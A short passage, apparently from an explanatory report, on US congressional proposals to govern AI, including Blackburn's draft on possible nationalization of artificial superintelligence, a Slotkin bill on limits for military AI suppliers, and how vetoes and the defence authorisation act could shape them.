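| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Raise "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence | Discussion draft |
| Republican bill on government shareholdings | Give agencies clear authority to buy shares in companies | Proposed |

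The Cairo Review reads Blackburn's wording as early contingency planning, not an immediate plan to take over a company. The Slotkin bill is closest to the limits Anthropic tried to keep in its contract, and it would apply to every supplier.

Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities. Those majorities may be more willing to limit the Pentagon, but Trump could veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. Legislators also disagree about whether a federal law should replace the states' own AI laws.

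Congress could also limit military use of AI through the defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year since 1961. Presidents find it hard to block because it also covers matters such as military pay. Trump vetoed that year's act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.
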